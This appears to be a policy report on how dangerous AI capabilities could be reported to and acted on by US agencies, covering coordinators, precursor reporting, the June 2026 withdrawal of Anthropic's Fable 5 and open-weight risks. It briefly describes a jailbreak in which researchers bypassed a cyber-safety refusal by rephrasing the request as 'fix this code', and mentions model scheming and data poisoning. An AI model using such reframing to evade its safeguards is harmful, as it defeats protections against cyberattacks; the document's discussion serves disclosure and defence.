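The researchers started from four gaps in how the United States handled this kind of knowledge. One was in evaluation. Tests might miss a dangerous capability, testers often couldn't run one company's test on another company's model, and people disagreed about which results were serious enough to report.

Some findings also went unreported because finders had good reasons to keep quiet. A company that reported an alarming result risked bad publicity and a leak of its trade secrets. An outside tester who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them, and one who made an illegal drug to test a model's recipe would certainly commit one. Many employees and contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and no law protected them if they spoke up.

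The coordination gap was that no office had the staff and authority to collect reports and pass them on. Under President Biden's 2023 order, companies' test results went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly administers export controls. But the government had previously used the legal power behind the order only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and the bureau wasn't set up to share reports widely with other agencies.

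Even if the right officials heard of a capability, they might not know who should respond, a problem the researchers called the defence gap. Health officials would clearly deal with a disease, but no agency was clearly responsible for a model that deceived people or acted on its own.

### From finder to defender

Anyone who discovers a capability is a finder. Most finders would work for the developer or for testers it hires, but academics, government testers and whistleblowers could report too. The finder reports the capability to the developer and a coordinator. The coordinator decides what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is, then sends the report to defenders. These include government agencies, rival AI companies whose models may have the same capability, cloud companies that could refuse to run a model, and firms that make DNA to order.

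The researchers sketched a standard report that would identify the developer and the model, mark how sensitive the information is, list every test for dual-use capabilities with its results, and describe the safeguards in place or planned. It would also record how much computing power the training used, on which chips and where.

To protect trade secrets, companies would leave the model's design, training data and training methods out of their disclosures, including any extra training after the main run. Leaving out the extra training could be a mistake. A capability that appears after $500 of extra training is more worrying than one that takes $5 million, because far more people could reproduce it.

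Each report would go to a standing working group, so the coordinator wouldn't have to work out which offices to call each time. The health department would lead on biological weapons, Homeland Security on chemical weapons, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency on nuclear and radiological ones. CISA would lead on cyberattacks and on deception and political manipulation. The coordinator would handle models that act on their own. If hundreds of lives were at risk, the president and the National Security Council would hear of it too.

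The researchers suggested four government bodies that could host the coordinator. The Bureau of Industry and Security already received reports, and the US AI Safety Institute had technical experts. CISA had long experience of passing warnings between government and industry, and the Energy Department had classified test facilities. An independent body like the CERT Coordination Center could also host it. That option might not require a new law, and the body could hire more easily if its staff didn't need security clearances.

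Companies might speak more freely to the institute than to a regulator. But the researchers also wanted penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, and a coordinator without legal powers would need a regulator to impose them. Companies would presumably know this, which could make them less open with the coordinator.

### Two imagined discoveries

The proposal includes two scenarios. In the cyber scenario, a leading AI company discovers that an unfinished model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The biological scenario concerns an open-source tool for designing biological molecules. People can train it further on pathogen data, and with each version, more of its designs are likely to work.

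| Step | Cyber capability | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer's testers notice it partway through training | Academic biosecurity researchers discover it while testing a new version before release |
| Report | The developer tells the coordinator | The academics tell the developer, which must report if the law requires it; if it stays silent, they can tell the coordinator |
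| Sorting | The coordinator sends the report to CISA | The coordinator sends the report to the biological group's lead, in the health or defence department |
| Checking | CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council | The lead agency checks the finding in a military laboratory and brings in public health agencies |
| First response | The developer guards the model more closely and restricts its release | Agencies assess which pathogens the tool could help design and strengthen defences against them |
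| Later response | Agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws across several industries so that owners can fix them; policymakers set security rules for developers | Agencies ask the developer to vet users; DNA firms improve their screening; medical researchers use the tool for vaccines |

The cyber scenario ends a year later, when a hostile state with a similar model attacks American infrastructure. The attack achieves very little because the owners have repaired the major flaws.

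Some of this has since happened. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected defenders first, and the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse uses such models to tell defenders what to fix first, according to S&P Global (2026). But models find flaws faster than software maintainers can fix them, and the attackers of autumn 2026 attacked without a model like Mythos.

The biological scenario ends instead with a list of continuing work. DNA firms generally screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and the tool could produce designs that this comparison misses. The researchers suggest that firms also look at what a sequence does. The tool could attach a signed digital certificate to each design, recording what the user had asked for, and DNA firms could demand to see it. This would work only if nearly all firms demanded the certificate, since a criminal needs just one that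 doesn't.

Vetting users is the weakest part of the response, because the developer can't impose it on copies of an open-source tool that people have already downloaded. In the scenario, defenders also have only 6–12 months before many others could build a similar tool. That might be enough time for DNA firms to agree on better screening, but probably not enough to develop a new vaccine.

### Which reports are urgent?

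A coordinator with hundreds of reports needs a way to rank them. The familiar 0-to-10 score for software flaws is a poor model because it concentrates on technical severity and doesn't show how many people use the software. The researchers preferred Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a scheme from Carnegie Mellon University that CISA also uses. Analysts answer questions such as whether attackers can automate the attack and how much the public would suffer, and the answers lead to a decision, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act", instead of a number.

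Suppose tests show that two models are equally good at breaking into company networks. Only the developer's staff can use one, but anyone can download the other. Both would get the same severity score. A decision-based scheme could put the private model under "Attend", which would give CISA's group time to use it for repairs, and the public model under "Act".

The scheme would need some changes for AI. It is very informative to know whether attackers are already using a flaw, but they are almost never already using the capabilities of an unreleased model. It would be more useful to ask how soon other people will have the same capability. Officials would also have to agree on what the categories mean, since one person might call a danger "high" if it could kill ten people and another only if it could kill a thousand.

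Several of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal worried that if each new model is only slightly better at something dangerous, none of them may seem worth an urgent report. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes addressing this by having developers report precursors, the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. The paper compares these to the skills a thief needs to empty a vault, who has to be able to hold tools, then use them precisely, then pick locks.

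Pistillo and Stix, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, would arrange the precursors of each danger in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would report a precursor when they first found it, before releasing the model. At the time, companies often published test results on release day or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report in August.

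The reports would go to government AI safety institutes, which would protect them more strictly as a model moved closer to the red line, and classify them if necessary. The institutes would also alert one another. They could do this as intelligence agencies do, by writing a "tearline" version of a secret report that gives partners the information they need without revealing the source. Most institutes have no power to punish companies, so Pistillo and Stix expected companies to be open with them. Because the EU's AI Office does have that power, they suggested separating its safety testers from its enforcement staff, or protecting companies that report, as the EU does when it waives fines for the first member of a cartel to confess.

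This would give defenders an earlier start than the 2024 proposal, but someone would first have to work out the precursors. Pistillo and Stix's only detailed example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and that danger comes from the model itself rather than from people who misuse it. The earliest zone for scheming includes being able to achieve goals, which nearly every current model can do, so officials would learn nothing from a report of it. A new model might also reach several zones in one training run, and the early warnings would all arrive together.

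### Would an information-sharing centre do?

In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators suggested that Congress consider an information-sharing centre for AI risks. The researchers who proposed coordinated disclosure didn't think it could replace their coordinator. Industries usually run such centres themselves, whereas reports of dangerous capabilities may need the protection that governments give to national security secrets. "AI risks" is also such a broad subject that a centre receiving reports about everything from biased hiring software to pathogens might take weeks to notice one about a dangerous capability.

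Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a narrower centre. Homeland Security would set it up for five leading developers, four cloud companies that run data centres, and agencies including the NSA, FBI and CISA. The agencies would share intelligence about attackers, and the companies would report incidents and new methods of attack, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from. Banerjee and Aarne want explicit antitrust protection for sharing such details, which existing rules don't necessarily cover. They also think the White House's plan for an AI centre leaves out the developers.

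Their centre is meant to protect models from tampering. A developer that found poisoned data could use it to warn rivals within hours, but the centre has no obvious place for reports of what a model that hasn't been tampered with can do.

A survey of specialists supports sharing, though less clearly than its headline ranking suggests. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts rated the importance of possible security projects and another seven estimated the effort involved. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, but that entry combines three projects with very different scores.

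| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government intelligence on threats for AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| An organisation for sharing information, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommendations for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Gekker and colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness as

C = I / (E × (N + 1)),

where I is average importance, E is average effort and N is the number of existing efforts with the same aim. The experts considered an AI-ISAC somewhat more important than the reporting recommendations. Its cost-effectiveness was about seven times lower because it would be harder to build, because more people were already working on it, or both.

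The importance ranking also depends heavily on individual votes. Experts gave each project 1 to 5 points, which the survey team converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one expert had given a project 5 points instead of 4, its average converted score would have risen by at least six. Intelligence sharing was only 0.14 behind the first-place project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. The survey therefore shows that specialists value information about attacks on AI companies, but it does not reliably show that they rank it second. None of the three projects concerns reports of what a model can do.

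### Making AI critical infrastructure

Another proposal is for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would give the industry a permanent place in the government's system for protecting essential services. In August 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called for this designation and argued that no company can defend the industry alone. Justice explains in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* that ARI doesn't want the industry's protection to depend solely on voluntary company measures.

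The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and health care. Members can get security software, up-to-date intelligence and help after an attack, often for free, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). ARI's proposed AI sector would include frontier models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. ARI wants CISA to lead it because the agency already looks after eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar case for data centres. Because they lack the designation, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the national response when someone attacks one.

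Like Banerjee and Aarne's centre, the designation would mainly protect AI from attackers. But it could also help protect the public from dangerous capabilities, because a developer with an alarming test result would at least know which agency to call.

Choosing that agency would be contentious. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expected a turf war over who should lead on AI security. The White House has since set up its AI task force without CISA. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that experts think the group may therefore struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

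### How much of the 2024 proposal exists?

| Part of the proposal | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One coordinator for capability reports | No. The NSA assesses cyber capabilities, Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and a Defense Department official is to build a warning system for incidents |
| A federal duty to report capabilities | No. The EU and some states have their own rules |
| A working group for each danger | None publicly known, though the White House task force has commissioned a report that covers cyber and biological risks |
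| Government testers | Yes, in Britain and the United States; the June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities |
| A standard form and ranking scheme | None for capabilities. CISA has a checklist for attacks on AI systems and flaws in them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers |
| Defensive use of a new capability | Yes for cyber, through early access and Gold Eagle |

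Defensive use has advanced the most, but biology has no public equivalent of Gold Eagle.

The researchers assumed in 2024 that Biden's reporting order was in force and that Congress might strengthen it, but President Trump revoked it seven months later. Their fallback was an agreement in which a company would promise to give the government accurate reports, and the government would promise to keep them confidential and use them only for agreed purposes. That now looks more realistic than a federal duty to report. They also recommended the 2015 sharing act as the model for a new law, but Congress has since let that act lapse twice.

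The leading agencies have also changed. The June order relies on the NSA, which the researchers didn't suggest as a coordinator, and gives only a consulting role to the US AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed.

They expected most important reports to come from 5–10 companies. That is still reasonable for the discovery of new capabilities, but open models now follow the frontier closely enough that a coordinator would also have to track who else had caught up. Their budget may also be too small. Before AI tools had made reports so easy to write, they estimated that 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough for 100–1,000 reports. A claim that a model can help design a pathogen would also take much longer to check than the reports that already strain PHP's security team.

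## What would limit such a system even if it were well built?

Even if Congress funded a coordinator with enough staff, a standard form and a list of officials to call about each danger, its advisories would have no legal force over private companies. The coordinator could tell hospitals and DNA firms what a new model can do, but it couldn't stop the developer from releasing it. In June 2026 the US government used its power over exports to take two models off the market, which may affect how freely developers report.

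### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

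The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who had got around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the model code containing known flaws and others they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they told it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

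Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that older and weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the one demonstration attack in the report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, by contrast, said that the trick made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's tests are the more specific evidence, but the company ran them on its own product during a dispute.

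The legal basis was also open to argument. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on a 2018 export law that lets it notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. A customer who types questions into Fable doesn't receive the model itself. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote use, which suggests that members doubted the existing law covered it.

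On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported trick more than 99% of the time.

### Does the power to stop a model discourage reports?

Anthropic lost its newest product for nearly three weeks because of one report about one jailbreak. To avoid a similar loss, a developer that finds a similar weakness might repair it quietly before telling anyone, or invite fewer outsiders to look for the next one.

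The public evidence since then suggests otherwise. Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give them earlier access to its models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later reported the weaknesses in encryption. But Anthropic made its promises on the day the government lifted the controls. A company also risks much less by reporting a weakness in encryption that everyone uses than by reporting one in a model it is about to sell. And outsiders wouldn't know if developers had kept quiet about weaknesses in their own models since June.

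Clear rules would probably do less damage to reporting than improvised orders, because developers can't predict the consequences of a report if officials decide each case separately. Later in June, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to partners officials had approved, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. Congress would have to pass that law, since the June executive order created no licensing power and, as Just Security argues, could not lawfully have created one by itself.

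Aviation offers a precedent for penalising violations while encouraging people to report them. American pilots who break a rule by accident can report it to NASA within ten days, and the aviation regulator then normally waives the penalty. NASA collects the reports because pilots are more willing to confide in a body that can't take away their licences. An AI law could likewise promise not to fine developers who promptly report a dangerous capability, while still letting a regulator delay the model's release. Because a delay would still do them serious harm, some developers would prefer to stay silent unless the law required them to report. LawAI, a legal research group, considers voluntary reporting insufficient and wants developers to be required to report incidents, with powers to investigate the serious ones. That duty would need to cover test results as well as incidents.

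### Models that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic could obey the order because Fable ran on computers it controlled. The maker of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that run on other people's computers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or more specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even if governments agreed to delete one, they could not prove to each other that no copies remained.

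Many of the most popular open models are Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 modified versions on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later.

American companies use Chinese open weight models too. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint investigation into why. It examined Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American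 ones.

The report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), shows why many people using such a model might not know that an agency's warning about it applies to them. A company can download the model, modify it, rename it and build it into a product without telling the buyer where it came from. The chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. This would help honest companies find out what they are running, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who chose the model deliberately.

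The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei's equipment was a threat, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. This is a discouraging precedent for governing by advisory, because the warning was early and public, yet for years the carriers cared more about the low price. A bill before Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicity alone would repeat the 2012 approach, so promoting a cheap alternative is probably the more useful part of the bill. That wouldn't reduce misuse, however, because nobody can recall an American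 open model either.

Defenders may have only months before open models catch up. Congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The gap may be shorter in hacking. In September 2026 an American developer, which the House report doesn't name, found that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, announced five months before. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST also rated the model highly, calling it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks. NIST's assessment supports the worry that open models are catching up, though it doesn't confirm that this one equals Mythos Preview.

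The size of the gap also matters less if a model that trails the best by half a year is still good enough to break into a bank, as it may be. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions within days, reportedly using a free Chinese attack tool with a DeepSeek model.

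An agency that wants to warn about open-weight models can at least test them without asking anybody. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Three days is too short to test biological capabilities carefully, but long enough to run a standard set of hacking tasks. Agencies can also use the most advanced American models to forecast what open models will be able to do. They could warn defenders as soon as a closed model shows a dangerous capability, assuming that an open one will have it in about six months. Mythos Preview would have given them five months' warning.

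Legal restrictions are unlikely to replace these warnings. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks only at certain chokepoints, and a published file has no such chokepoint. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have also left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

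### Agencies that spy and companies that sell

The NSA, which decides which models are capable enough for the government's testing arrangement, also breaks into foreign networks. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is both a danger to warn about and a tool the agency would like to have. The equities process gives other departments a vote on whether to disclose software flaws, but no published rule gives them a vote on disclosing a model's capabilities. Foreign readers in particular have reason to wonder what the agency is leaving out of its warnings. CBS News carried a press report that described the source of the June 2026 Five Eyes statement as a "spy agency alliance".

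Germany's cybersecurity agency belongs to the interior ministry and is separate from the foreign intelligence service. The disadvantage of this separation is that the people who issue warnings depend on others for secret information. People who know how to attack are also often the best judges of whether an attack works, as the NSA's and GCHQ's part in the encryption episode showed. As a compromise, the intelligence agencies could check a finding while a civilian body decides what to publish, with a deadline that the intelligence agencies can't extend on their own.

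Companies have conflicts of interest too. Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report on Fable, is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and develops its own AI models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hinder it. Moussouris's company sells advice on handling vulnerabilities, and Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Someone with no ties would know much less about the subject, so the practical answer is to declare such interests and ask for a second opinion.

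Political quarrels are harder to declare. The Pentagon had already stopped working with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to do so. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Officials may have been sincerely worried about Fable, but the public couldn't tell whether the order came from concern or a grudge. An agency can protect itself from this suspicion by testing every comparable model in the same way and publishing the results together.

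### Who would do the work?

CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to roughly 2,400 by the end. An agency can replace a departed analyst more easily than the analyst's contacts at water utilities, and urgent warnings depend on those contacts. The White House also asked Congress to cut CISA's fiscal 2026 budget by almost $500 million, or about a sixth. By contrast, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls has sought to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reports.

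Some large companies have stopped waiting for federal help. In February 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to coordinate their defences and prepare for a major crisis. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, links the alliance to a loss of faith in the government's willingness and ability to help. The alliance may well protect its members better than CISA could, but a rural hospital has no comparable group to turn to.

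No agency is an obvious choice to issue biological warnings. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often exceeded human experts' knowledge of biology. CISA isn't equipped to judge such a claim. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sends urgent notices to health departments, doctors and laboratories through its Health Alert Network, but these are usually about outbreaks that have already begun. Another part of the federal health department has published guidance for DNA synthesis firms on screening orders. A warning about a model would need both offices and someone who understands how the model was tested, and the CDC has lost many staff since 2025.

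Fixing these problems at the centre would not be expensive. A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure estimated that a coordinator would need about $8 million a year, roughly 0.3% of what CISA was spending. Even at five times that figure, cost wouldn't be a good reason not to build one. Hospitals and utilities bear the larger cost because they have to act on the warnings, and a better-staffed coordinator would send them more.

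### Twenty-three alarms, about four of them real

The coordinator might receive 200 reports in a year, 4 of which describe a serious danger. If its staff's first check recognised 90% of the serious reports and wrongly passed 10% of the rest, they would forward on average 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 serious reports and 0.1 × 196 = 19.6 false alarms. An official who received a forwarded report should then expect it to be a false alarm roughly five times out of six, even though the check is right nine times out of ten.

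The reason is that serious reports are rare. If r is the share of all reports that are serious, s the share of serious ones that the check catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly passes, then the serious share of what reaches the official is

sr / (sr + f(1 − r)).

With r at 2%, f matters far more than s.

| Change to the check | Serious reports forwarded | False alarms forwarded | Share that are serious |
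|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 19.6 | 15% |
| Catch 99% of serious reports | 4.0 | 19.6 | 17% |
| Wrongly pass 5% of the rest | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Wrongly pass 1% of the rest | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Repeat the original check independently | 3.2 | 2.0 | 62% |

Adding a second check is the easiest improvement, but it raises the expected number of missed dangers from 0.4 to nearly 0.8 a year. The calculation also assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated, but two teams that use the same test on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes.

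It can make sense to forward a report that is probably wrong. If ignoring a real danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, forwarding is worthwhile whenever a report has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being serious, or about 5%. The 23 reports are well above that threshold. But this calculation leaves out the effect of earlier false alarms, and people who have already had five may not read the next report.

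The United States faced this problem with the five-colour terror alert it introduced in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. The colours ranged from green for a low risk to red for a severe one. In nine years, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The alert reached red only once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. Cities paid for extra police whenever the level rose to orange, but ordinary commuters did not know what to do differently. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 election, but others in the administration denied this.

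The Department of Homeland Security abolished its colour-coded threat levels in April 2011. The alerts that replaced them were to describe a particular threat, recommend precautions and expire on a set date. These were clear improvements, but the department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a milder notice, the bulletin, for dangers that were real but not specific enough for an alert. An agency that warns about AI would face the same choice between keeping a general warning permanently in force and setting a standard so strict that it never warns.

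Ranking reports before anyone acts on them would help. After the June order, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a way to score jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker needs to do and how easily others could find them. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. Anthropic benefits from a standard that makes its own episode look minor. Still, if officials had asked an independent tester on 12 June whether weaker models could do the same, they might have started with a phone call rather than an order.

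The cost of acting on each alarm also matters. An agency can spend very little to ask a developer to repeat a test or to brief a few DNA firms privately. If it issues public alerts only for reports that still seem credible after those steps, most false alarms will reach only people whose job is to check them. Agencies could also publish how many of their past alerts were justified, so readers know how seriously to take the next one.

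### Who hears first, and who doesn't hear

The June order applied to foreigners wherever they lived, including the defenders of allied countries. When the government relented, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and Anthropic was still negotiating for its international partners at the end of the month. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but it is uncertain whether such cooperation can continue. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain couldn't repeat the public warning it gave about Mythos Preview in April without Washington's permission.

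Export controls on dangerous knowledge can also restrict warnings about it. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list in terms so broad that they covered vulnerability disclosure and help for victims of an attack. Moussouris was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly think that rules against the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk. An American AI developer that wanted to tell a German DNA firm what its model had produced might first need legal advice, and perhaps an export licence.

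Most countries are outside these arrangements. Although their hospitals run much the same software as American ones, these countries have no institute to test models, no leading developer to ask, and no Five Eyes membership, so they hear of a danger when everyone else does, including the attackers.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Including risks is promising because it could cover a capability that nobody has misused yet. The G20 also includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call in November. But the group works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the compact may end up as a list of principles. Burnham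 has indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI.

Even a modest agreement could settle who contacts whom. Under the World Health Organization's rules, each country names an office that can be reached at any hour, and a government must report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The G20 could adopt both rules for dangerous AI capabilities without creating a new institution.

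Governments can also undermine such an arrangement by penalizing a country for reporting, as they have under the health rules. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reports a dangerous capability in its leading company's model might expect similar treatment, such as foreign bans on the company's products. The compact would therefore be more useful if its members also promised not to punish whoever reports first.
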